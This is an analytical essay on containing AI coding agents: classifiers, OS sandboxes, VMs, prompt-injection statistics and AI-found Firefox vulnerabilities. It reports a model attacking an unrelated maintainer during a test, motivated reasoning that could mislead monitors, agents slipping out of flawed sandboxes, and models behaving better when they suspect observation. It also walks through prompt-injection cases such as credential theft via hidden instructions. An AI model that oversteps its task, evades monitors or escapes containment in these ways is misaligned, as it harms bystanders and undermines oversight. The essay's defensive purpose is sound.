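Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

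### Why neither is a reference monitor

Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A classifier can nearly meet the first condition because the framework's ordinary code controls when it runs. In auto mode, a user's permission rules take effect before the classifier, so a command allowed by those rules can skip the check. Anthropic disables rules in this mode that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.

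A large language model cannot meet his other two conditions, verifiability and resistance to tampering. Nobody can establish what it will decide in every case by reading through it, as a reviewer might with a few hundred lines of code. Its decisions are probabilistic, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an approval. Anthropic accepts that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

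An attacker can also influence the decision without touching the model's code or memory. The rules and the attacker's text arrive in one stream, so the role labels are only more input to the agent's model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes failures in which a model gives too much weight to the lower-priority request. Always ignoring instructions in tool messages would not solve the problem because, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out, the same email can be information in one task and an instruction in another, depending on the rest of the conversation.

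A separate classifier may receive less of the attacker's text, but it still has to judge commands written by a model that may have processed all of it. Anthropic has added categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outsider, that the classifier should never approve. These prohibitions are absolute, but a model still decides whether a particular upload falls under one. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, applies its policies in code.

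### Small failure rates over many attempts

Published success rates for prompt injection have become very low for some models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud.

| Agent | Safeguard outside the model | Successful attacks |
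|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

Claude itself resisted nearly all of the attacks, so there were almost none left for auto mode to stop. The Codex rows are better evidence that an added check can help. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and did not adapt to the agents in the test. The setup also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions.

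A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, sometimes includes tests with adaptive attackers. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) cites the card as saying that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41 per cent, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

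What such a figure means depends heavily on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.4 per cent, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 52 | 19% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

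If 0.41 per cent is the success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed more often than not. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, it already includes the effect of repeated attempts. Even if 720 independent attempts produced no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts provide less information than 720 independent ones would, because it repeated each scenario ten times.

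Attempts are rarely independent. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the formula predicts that workers would succeed on 19 per cent of tasks after about 52 attempts each, but they succeeded on 11.7 per cent. The most likely reason is that some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack that cannot work does not raise the success rate.

When the researchers trained a model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate started low but kept rising. Adding the monitor slowed the rise considerably. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a widely used agent, so the victim may see only the attempt that works.

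### When nobody has misled the agent

Ranking instructions does little to restrain an agent that oversteps while pursuing its own user's task. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with it. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. The model was continuing from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. This did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with 16 such additions. When the researchers asked it about the attack separately, about four additions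 were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task.

So the model could make the right judgement, but did not act on it while pursuing its goal. An explicit ban worked much better than evidence. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The ban might have been more effective in a system message, where developers usually put such limits. Anthropic reported that, in another incident, Mythos 5 also took offensive actions even after researchers made it clearer that the setting was real.

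The researchers call the model's excuses "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. These excuses can also mislead a second model that reads the agent's reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

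In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test more often, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being observed. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

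Anthropic has since tested its models on more ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 environments, and that six models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

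The newer models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 per cent. Misuse means using outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

Plain rules had a large effect, as in the UK institute's experiment. Describing the sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made the models 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost made little difference. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Giving the agent a way to report a weakness also helped, because it then had an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task.

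Siren shows that when a sandbox has a flaw, the agent's instructions strongly affect whether the agent uses it. It cannot show, as Faisal concludes, that clear rules do more to contain an agent than any sandbox, because Anthropic deliberately put a flaw in every sandbox used.

### What a model can judge that other layers cannot

The best argument for in-model restrictions is that only a model can consider what an action is for. Anthropic reports that in one session of its staff's use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

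A kernel could identify the first action only as a connection to a website. An allowlist could exclude the site, but that would also stop users who wanted to publish there. The classifier could compare the action with the request. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because a command that is routine with one destination can leak code with another.

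In-model restrictions also reduce how often an agent tests the other layers, which makes a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw safer. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. The models in Siren reached outside in at most 3.7 per cent of scenarios when they had clear rules, a reporting tool and the chance to review known weaknesses.

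The classifier can catch some of the remaining cases. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100 per cent of the misuse cases when Anthropic replayed them. However, a replay does not show what the agent would have tried next.

These benefits are greatest when the agent is careless or too eager. A determined attacker can test the model as often as they choose, and an agent that has persuaded itself to attack may not follow its own better judgement. After its July incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm even if the models in them behave unexpectedly.

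## 2025 to 2026: Coding agents run inside operating-system sandboxes

A coding agent on a developer's own computer normally runs commands with the developer's ambient authority. Claude Code's main safeguard was asking the user before each command until October 2025, when Anthropic introduced a sandbox that lets the agent work within fixed limits (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). OpenAI's Codex had shipped with one in April 2025. According to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026), GitHub's Copilot and the Cursor editor also had one by October 2026.

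### Rules for individual processes

The lightest sandboxes rely on the kernel's access checks. On macOS, all four agents use Seatbelt, which checks what a process tries to do against a list of rules. The tool that starts a program under Seatbelt comes with every Mac, but Willison (2025) found it "grossly under-documented".

On Linux, developers combine several sandboxing mechanisms. Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the file system for itself and every program it starts. Seccomp, which Chrome also uses, filters system calls. Bubblewrap runs a command in an environment where some folders are missing or read-only and the network may be unavailable. In late 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It now uses bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock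 as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

Every program that a command starts inherits the same limits. The kernel therefore restricts even a hostile script in a package that the command installs, whereas a command allowlist would miss that script.

If a command needs the network, a proxy outside the sandbox acts as its broker and checks each server's name against a list. In Claude Code's sandbox, the command has no other route out. Cornelißen explains that Copilot's protection is weaker on Windows because it depends on programs obeying a setting that tells them to use the proxy. A program that ignores the setting avoids the check, so the check doesn't meet Anderson's condition that a reference monitor should always be invoked.

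A process confined this way still shares the host's kernel and any files and installed programs that the rules leave visible. The sandbox adds little delay, but some programs stop working. Anthropic lists Docker and most database clients among those that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. A user can exempt a command by name, and it then runs with all the user's rights. Java's administrators faced a similar choice between tracking down a missing permission and granting everything.

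Bubblewrap can also conflict with other protections. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop ordinary programs from using a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, because the feature exposes more kernel code to attack. Anthropic's instructions make an exception for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole computer.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

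Containers use many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so they are not automatically harder to escape. Their advantage is that the whole agent can run inside, without the user's files unless somebody mounts them (makes a host folder available in the container). Pillar Security, a security company, notes that a container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker with a suitable kernel flaw can get out. The company gives a start-up time of about 90 milliseconds for one container product. Somebody also has to prepare a container with the tools the project needs.

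OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers. For local agents, Eclipse Enclave creates a container for each session, shows the agent only the folders the user mounts, and sends the agent's traffic through a gateway with a list of permitted domains.

gVisor puts another layer between the container and the host. It intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them in a separate program that reimplements much of the Linux kernel. The host's kernel still does some of the work, but hostile code can reach much less of it directly. In return, system calls take longer and some software doesn't run.

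A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the processor or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to escape. Running a second operating system takes extra time and memory. MicroVMs such as Amazon's Firecracker reduce both by omitting most of the simulated devices, which also leaves less code to attack.

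| Boundary | What the agent still shares with the host | Main cost | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The kernel and whatever the rules leave visible | Some programs fail | Codex and Cursor on the user's computer |
| Container | The kernel and mounted folders | Preparing the container | Codex in the cloud |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface, and mounted folders | Slower system calls | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service |
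| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the processor and mounted folders | Memory and start-up time | Claude Cowork and Claude Code's cloud sessions |

Developers can also choose a stronger boundary than the default. According to Anthropic, Docker offers a free microVM product that can run Claude Code and gives the agent its own copy of Docker. Willison (2026) released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that send every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) to a separate Linux sandbox. One uses a virtual machine, another Apple's containers and the third WebAssembly.

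The table is ordered by how hard it is to break out through a flaw in the kernel, and doesn't account for the access a user grants. A virtual machine with the user's home folder mounted and an open network protects a password less well than a few process rules that block the network. How strong a sandbox needs to be also depends on the job. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey, suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents but not for tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

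### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

The two agents' sandboxes have similar rules, but only Codex turns its sandbox on by default. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on |
| Files a command can read | Almost all | Almost all, including files that hold passwords and keys |
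| Files a command can change | Those in the project and temporary folders | Those in the project and a temporary folder |
| Network | Off | Only approved domains, and the list starts empty |

Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. Its web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to put text in front of the model. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. An option nicknamed `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

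Both agents keep parts of the project folder read-only, including some of their own settings. Otherwise a command could loosen the rules for the next one. This is Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, which the framework checks. MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent more tools, run with the user's full access. The University of Vermont warns its staff and students that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A user can close these gaps by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

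A second gap is that when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. The user decides in manual mode, and a classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has bypassed permission checks, the command runs without review. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. Unless they do, the protection from the kernel's limits depends on the judgement of whoever grants exceptions.

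After adding the sandbox to Claude Code, Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. Users get this reduction only if they choose to let sandboxed commands run without approval, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains. Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, so fewer prompts may also mean better answers. The 84 per cent figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, which is harder to determine.

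### One stolen key under different limits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project from the internet. The project's instructions contain a hidden line telling the agent to read the developer's SSH key, which is used to log in to the company's servers, and send it to an attacker. The line deceives the model, which writes a command that does both.

| Limits on the command | Can it read the key? | Can it send the key to the attacker? | Result |
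|---|---|---|---|
| Files: no changes outside the project | Yes | Yes | The attacker gets the key |
| Files: no reading or changes outside the project | No | It has nothing to send | The key is safe, but the attacker can get the project's code and any passwords stored with it |
| Network: approved servers only | Yes | No | The key stays on the computer for now, but the command can change any of the user's files |
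| Network, and no changes outside the project | Yes | No | The key is safe as long as the network limit holds |
| Network, and no reading or changes outside the project | No | No | The attacker has to defeat two limits |

The first row shows why file limits alone are not enough, since sandboxes often restrict changing files but not reading them. Network limits alone are not enough either, because the command could alter a file that a program with network access later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore says that effective sandboxing needs both kinds of limit.

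The fourth row matches Codex's default and Claude Code's sandbox when a user turns it on without changing other settings. In both cases, only the network limit protects the key. A developer can get the setup in the fifth row by adding a rule that hides the key, but Claude Code has no built-in list of files to hide, so the developer has to know where the secrets are.

The key may leave the computer even when the attacker gets nothing. If the command prints the key, the framework sends that output to the model's provider as part of the model's input, and a sandbox around the command doesn't prevent this.

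Anthropic tested a similar attack on itself in an authorised exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts.

This rate is far higher than the fractions of a per cent at which prompt injection succeeds against Anthropic's models in some tests. The attack worked more often because the instruction came from the user, whose requests the model is supposed to follow, which also left a classifier little to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the connection. The 25 attempts used a single prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often such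 emails would work in general, but they show that a low injection rate doesn't mean a model will resist harmful instructions that come from the user.

### Anthropic's three products

In May 2026 Anthropic published the fullest account so far of how a company contains its agents, which it has since revised. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox products are too poorly documented for him to judge, praised the account. It covers three products, and Anthropic chose each product's boundary partly based on whether the typical user could tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

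Claude runs code in claude.ai inside a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. Before launch, Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

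Claude Code needs access to the user's own files and tools. Anthropic assumed that developers could read shell commands, so it started with approval prompts and added the process sandbox when users began to tire of the prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the agent going wrong instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects such monitoring to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

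Claude Cowork does office work for people who may never have used a shell. Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge the agent's commands, so it put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access Claude's settings folder and the folders the user selects, while the user's passwords stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked.

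Cowork at first ran its whole agent framework inside a virtual machine. No program outside could grant the framework an exception, unlike in Claude Code, where a persuasive prompt or a tired user can get a command run outside the sandbox. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the framework out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer.

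The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude writes, and Anthropic says that moving the framework out of it therefore had little effect on security. But the trusted computing base has grown. The framework now handles the model's requests outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in the framework could expose more than before. The local servers have the same access as any program the user installs, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

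The account describes four problems that Anthropic had not foreseen.

| Product | What went wrong | What Anthropic changed or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A downloaded project's settings could run code before the user had agreed to trust the project | Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it processes those settings |
| Claude Code | An employee ran a malicious prompt that arrived by email | Network limits and file rules that keep credentials out of reach |
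| Claude Cowork | Hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account | A proxy now rejects requests that do not carry the session's own token |
| Claude Cowork | Companies' security software could not see inside the virtual machine | Administrators can export logs afterwards, but cannot monitor events live |

In the first case, the attacker's code ran before the sandbox or the prompts took effect, so neither could stop it. Researchers reported three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026.

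In the upload case, Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list of permitted destinations. The attacker's file contained a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude followed the file's instructions to upload the user's files to Anthropic with that key. Every isolation mechanism worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

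Anthropic used to think of its list as a set of safe places, but now treats each entry as permission to do anything that anyone can do at that address. The repaired proxy checks whose credential a request carries as well as where the request is going. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot otherwise tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The missing information in Hardy's story was also whose authority a request was using.

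Anthropic concludes that standard components are safer than custom ones. In its experience, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held, while its own proxy failed. This is a company's account of its own products, and it covers only the failures that somebody noticed. It fits Chrome's record, in which attackers mostly got out through permitted services. But every product needs some custom parts, because somebody has to write rules for which files and servers an agent needs, and code to enforce some of them.

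### What a working sandbox still lets through

The most direct weakness is a mount that covers too much. If the agent needs one project but the user mounts the whole home folder, even the strongest virtual machine exposes the rest of the folder. A mount can also grant more power than it appears to. For example, giving a command access to the socket that programs use to control Docker effectively gives it control of the host. Even a narrow mount can do harm if it is writable, since the agent may damage the project it is working on.

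Permitted destinations are harder to narrow down. A developer may allow a large code-sharing site so that the agent can download libraries, but anyone can open an account there and receive files. Claude Code's proxy does not inspect encrypted connections by default. Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the server name the program supplies, which may not be where the traffic ends up. OpenAI says its rules control where traffic goes but do not establish that the destination is trustworthy. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

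Dean and colleagues' 1996 attack on Java applets, which relied on a hostile name server, also remains a concern. Codex now checks whether a permitted domain name resolves to a private address, such as that of a machine inside a company's network, and blocks the connection if it does. OpenAI says this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the name could resolve to a different address by the time the connection is made.

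Credentials inside the sandbox are available to whatever runs there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Both companies therefore try to keep the credentials elsewhere:

- Codex in the cloud makes secrets available while it installs a project's software, then removes them before the agent starts.
- Claude Code can give a command a meaningless placeholder instead of a password. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real password only in requests to approved servers.
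- In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate service holds the user's GitHub token. It checks what the agent is sending, including whether it is going to the right branch of the project, and only then attaches the token.

With the last two methods, an attacker who deceives the agent cannot copy the credential and use it later from another computer. The agent can still use the credential through the proxy, so the protection depends on how narrowly the proxy limits each request. The GitHub service comes closest to the specific rights Hardy wanted, because it permits one action on one branch.

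An agent can also affect programs outside its sandbox through the files it writes. In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security reported that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity had acted on files that the agents wrote inside, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. This made the trusted programs confused deputies.

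The kernel had no rule to enforce here, since the agent was allowed to write the files and the other programs were allowed to read them. Abadi and Fournet had described the same gap in stack inspection, which no longer checked a plug-in's permissions once the plug-in had returned. OpenAI tells users to be careful about letting an agent change scripts, start-up files and shared folders, because other programs may run them later without a sandbox. Codex and Claude Code protect some of these files automatically, but their developers have to work out which files other programs trust and update the list as those programs change. Java's maintainers similarly had to keep extending their list of restricted packages.

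## 2026: Isolation tested by AI that finds vulnerabilities

Browsers built their security record against human attackers, who may need months to find one usable flaw. An AI agent that can find flaws might need only hours, and it would be searching from inside the sandbox. Much of the public evidence on how well process-level isolation holds up against AI models that can find flaws comes from Mozilla, which used such models in 2026 to audit its Firefox browser. Like Chrome, Firefox runs web pages in sandboxed processes, called content processes, and a privileged parent process acts as their broker.

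### The audit of Firefox

The work began at Anthropic, where researchers chose Firefox as a hard test for Claude Opus 4.6 because it is complex and thoroughly tested. The model could reproduce many old Firefox flaws, but it might have seen them in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new ones. It reported the first after twenty minutes. Over two weeks in February, it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities. Fourteen were high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of such flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the model also found 90 other bugs. Some were of a kind that fuzzing often finds, but others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

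*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla then built itself. A model searches part of the source code for a bug, then writes and runs a test to check its guess. Older models had only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful. When the model looks for ways out of the sandbox, it is allowed to change any code that runs only in the content process. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process, the same assumption Chromium's designers made in 2008.

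Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. The monthly totals come from a Mozilla chart that Willison transcribed:

| Month | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

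Mozilla fixed more security bugs in April than the 258 it fixed in all of 2025. It found about four-fifths of April's bugs using AI models. Outside researchers reported 41, and most of the rest came from fuzzing and other methods. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Published counts of vulnerabilities can differ widely because Mozilla used to group many bugs under one entry. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the official advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that these counts alone do not reliably measure security. The jump in April mainly reflects a much more thorough search, since some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

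### How many flaws led out of the sandbox

Mozilla did not say what share of the 271 flaws concerned the process sandbox. It published twelve sample reports from the wider effort, and four of them describe a possible route from a compromised content process into the parent process. Mozilla calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary", so this one-third share is not a reliable estimate for the whole set.

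One of the four broke the principle behind Chromium's Rule of 2. A compromised content process could send the parent process a wallpaper image to decode, so a flaw in the image decoder would have given an attacker the parent's privileges. Finding this required understanding which data the parent should trust, and fuzzers are poorly suited to that. Another sample report concerned RLBox, the tool that confines some of Firefox's libraries within a process. A check on values copied out of the confined library had a gap. An attacker who used it would have escaped RLBox but remained inside the process sandbox.

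These results change how to interpret the browsers' good record. Google's zero-day review counts only flaws that attackers used, so its low numbers don't rule out many flaws that nobody had yet found. The process boundary may have held partly because finding a way through it took so much work.

But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A flaw in the JavaScript engine, for example, gives an attacker control of only one sandboxed process. Mozilla usually rates a bug's severity without building an exploit. In February Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found into working attacks. The model succeeded with two, after several hundred runs that cost about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox.

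Anthropic expected models to get better at exploiting flaws before long, and they did. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, which concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an AI agent with strong hacking skills.

An agent also starts from a better position than someone attacking a browser. A coding agent with a shell can already run any program inside its sandbox, so it needs only a flaw that lets it out. It may have hours to experiment, and can often read the source code of the software that confines it. But the agent's owner can do things that a browser maker can't, such as choose what the sandbox contains, watch what the agent does and shut it down.

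### Removing a whole class of flaws

The most encouraging result of Mozilla's audit is that some attacks failed. In JavaScript, objects typically inherit their behaviour from a shared object called a prototype. Code that can change a prototype can alter the behaviour of every object that inherits from it, including objects that more trusted code uses. In recent years several researchers had escaped Firefox's process sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the parent process.

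Instead of fixing these routes one at a time, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that code could no longer change them. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI audit and found many attempts to escape this way, all of which the frozen prototypes had blocked. Hardened JavaScript freezes shared objects for the same reason.

Patching a single flaw leaves similar ones in place, and AI has made them easier to find. Freezing the prototypes removed something that all these attacks needed, so Mozilla did not have to find each attack first. Java's maintainers, by contrast, had mostly kept adding to their list of restricted packages. The rules that Coker and colleagues proposed for Java in 2015 were closer to Mozilla's approach.

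Mozilla did not say how many attempts the change blocked, or how many of those would otherwise have succeeded. The model also found other ways towards the parent process, so closing one class of flaw did not secure the whole boundary. Still, the blocked attempts show that a structural defence designed for human attackers can also stop attempts by a capable model.

Mozilla is also reducing what an attacker gains from each flaw. In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced a plan to put graphics code in its own sandboxed process on every operating system during the year. Graphics code was a common way out of Chrome's sandbox in 2025. At the same time, Mozilla stopped treating flaws in Firefox's graphics code as full sandbox escapes when setting bounties.

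### Whether defenders will run out of flaws to fix

Mozilla thinks that defenders will eventually benefit as flaws become cheap to find. In its view, attackers have an advantage when some flaws are too expensive to find by machine, because they can spend months looking for just one. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that closing this gap "erodes the attacker’s long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, similarly predicted in August 2026 that AI would make software so secure that police and intelligence agencies would lose much of their ability to hack into devices.

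Flaws were still being found in the autumn. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the release of 27 October fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity. At least three could have let an attacker bypass the sandbox. This may be partly because newer models find flaws that older ones missed, and because developers keep adding code.

Even if Mozilla's prediction proves right, fixes protect only the computers that have installed them. Mozilla hides the details of security bugs until most users have updated, but Firefox is open source, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix and work out what was wrong. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. Mozilla has released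 new versions of Firefox more often since September.

### Giving an agent less to attack

An agent can exploit only the code it can reach, so the most direct defence is to remove whatever the job does not need. A virtual machine may simulate a display, a network card and other devices, and each requires code on the host to handle input from inside the virtual machine. Removing a device protects the host from every flaw in that code, including undiscovered ones. Filtering system calls does the same for the kernel. Trail of Bits recommends virtualisation software designed from the start to expose very little, as microVMs are, and gVisor applies a similar idea to containers.

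Memory-safe languages prevent many of the remaining flaws. Mozilla filed 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 under three group entries for memory-safety mistakes. It had found some of these bugs without Mythos. Writing a broker or a simulated device in Rust would prevent most mistakes of this kind, but it would not have prevented the wallpaper flaw, in which the parent process accepted a job that it should have left to a less privileged process.

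An agent that runs alone on a separate machine with no passwords or personal files gains little by escaping, even if it takes over the whole machine. Spectre attacks can't read other people's data there, because the machine has none in memory. The owner has to pay for a machine that may often be idle, and still has to isolate it from the rest of the network.

Cutting off the network entirely protects other computers and prevents the agent from sending out stolen data. This suits jobs that can start with all the files and libraries they need. If a job needs a proxy, the agent has one more program to attack, so the proxy needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

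Rapid patching is especially important because an agent on an outdated host may not need to find a new vulnerability. A fix can reach the Linux kernel's developers long before it reaches users of older, stable versions. Trail of Bits now advises treating any system that waits for fixes as vulnerable. It also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and starting each job in a fresh environment, so the agent cannot keep building on earlier progress.

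### When two layers are better than one

Designers often put one sandbox inside another. Suppose a is the chance that an agent gets through the first layer during a job, and b is the chance that it gets through the second. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets through both is

a × b.

If each chance is 5 per cent, the result is 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400.

This calculation fails if one flaw can defeat both layers. A command that runs under bubblewrap inside an ordinary container has two sets of limits, but the same kernel enforces both. Let s be the chance that the agent finds a flaw that defeats both layers, and let a′ and b′ be its chances of getting through each layer in some other way. The chance of a complete escape is then

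s + (1 − s) × a′ × b′.

The next table keeps the total chance of getting through each layer at 5 per cent and changes only how much of it comes from shared flaws. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of finding a shared flaw | Chance of getting through both layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 1% | 1.2%, or about 1 in 86 |
| 2.5% | 2.6%, or about 1 in 39 |
| 5% | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw makes a complete escape more than four times as likely, and in the last row the second layer adds no protection. Two layers therefore work best when they depend on different code. In Firefox, RLBox relies mainly on a compiler and checks in the browser's code, while the process sandbox around it relies on the operating system.

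A second layer also helps less as agents become more capable. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each layer, an independent second layer makes an escape twenty times less likely, but if a better agent has a 50 per cent chance, the second layer only halves the risk. The two chances may not be independent either, because a model skilled enough to break one layer is more likely to be able to break the other, even if the layers share no code.

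### Whether sandboxing is enough for a rogue agent

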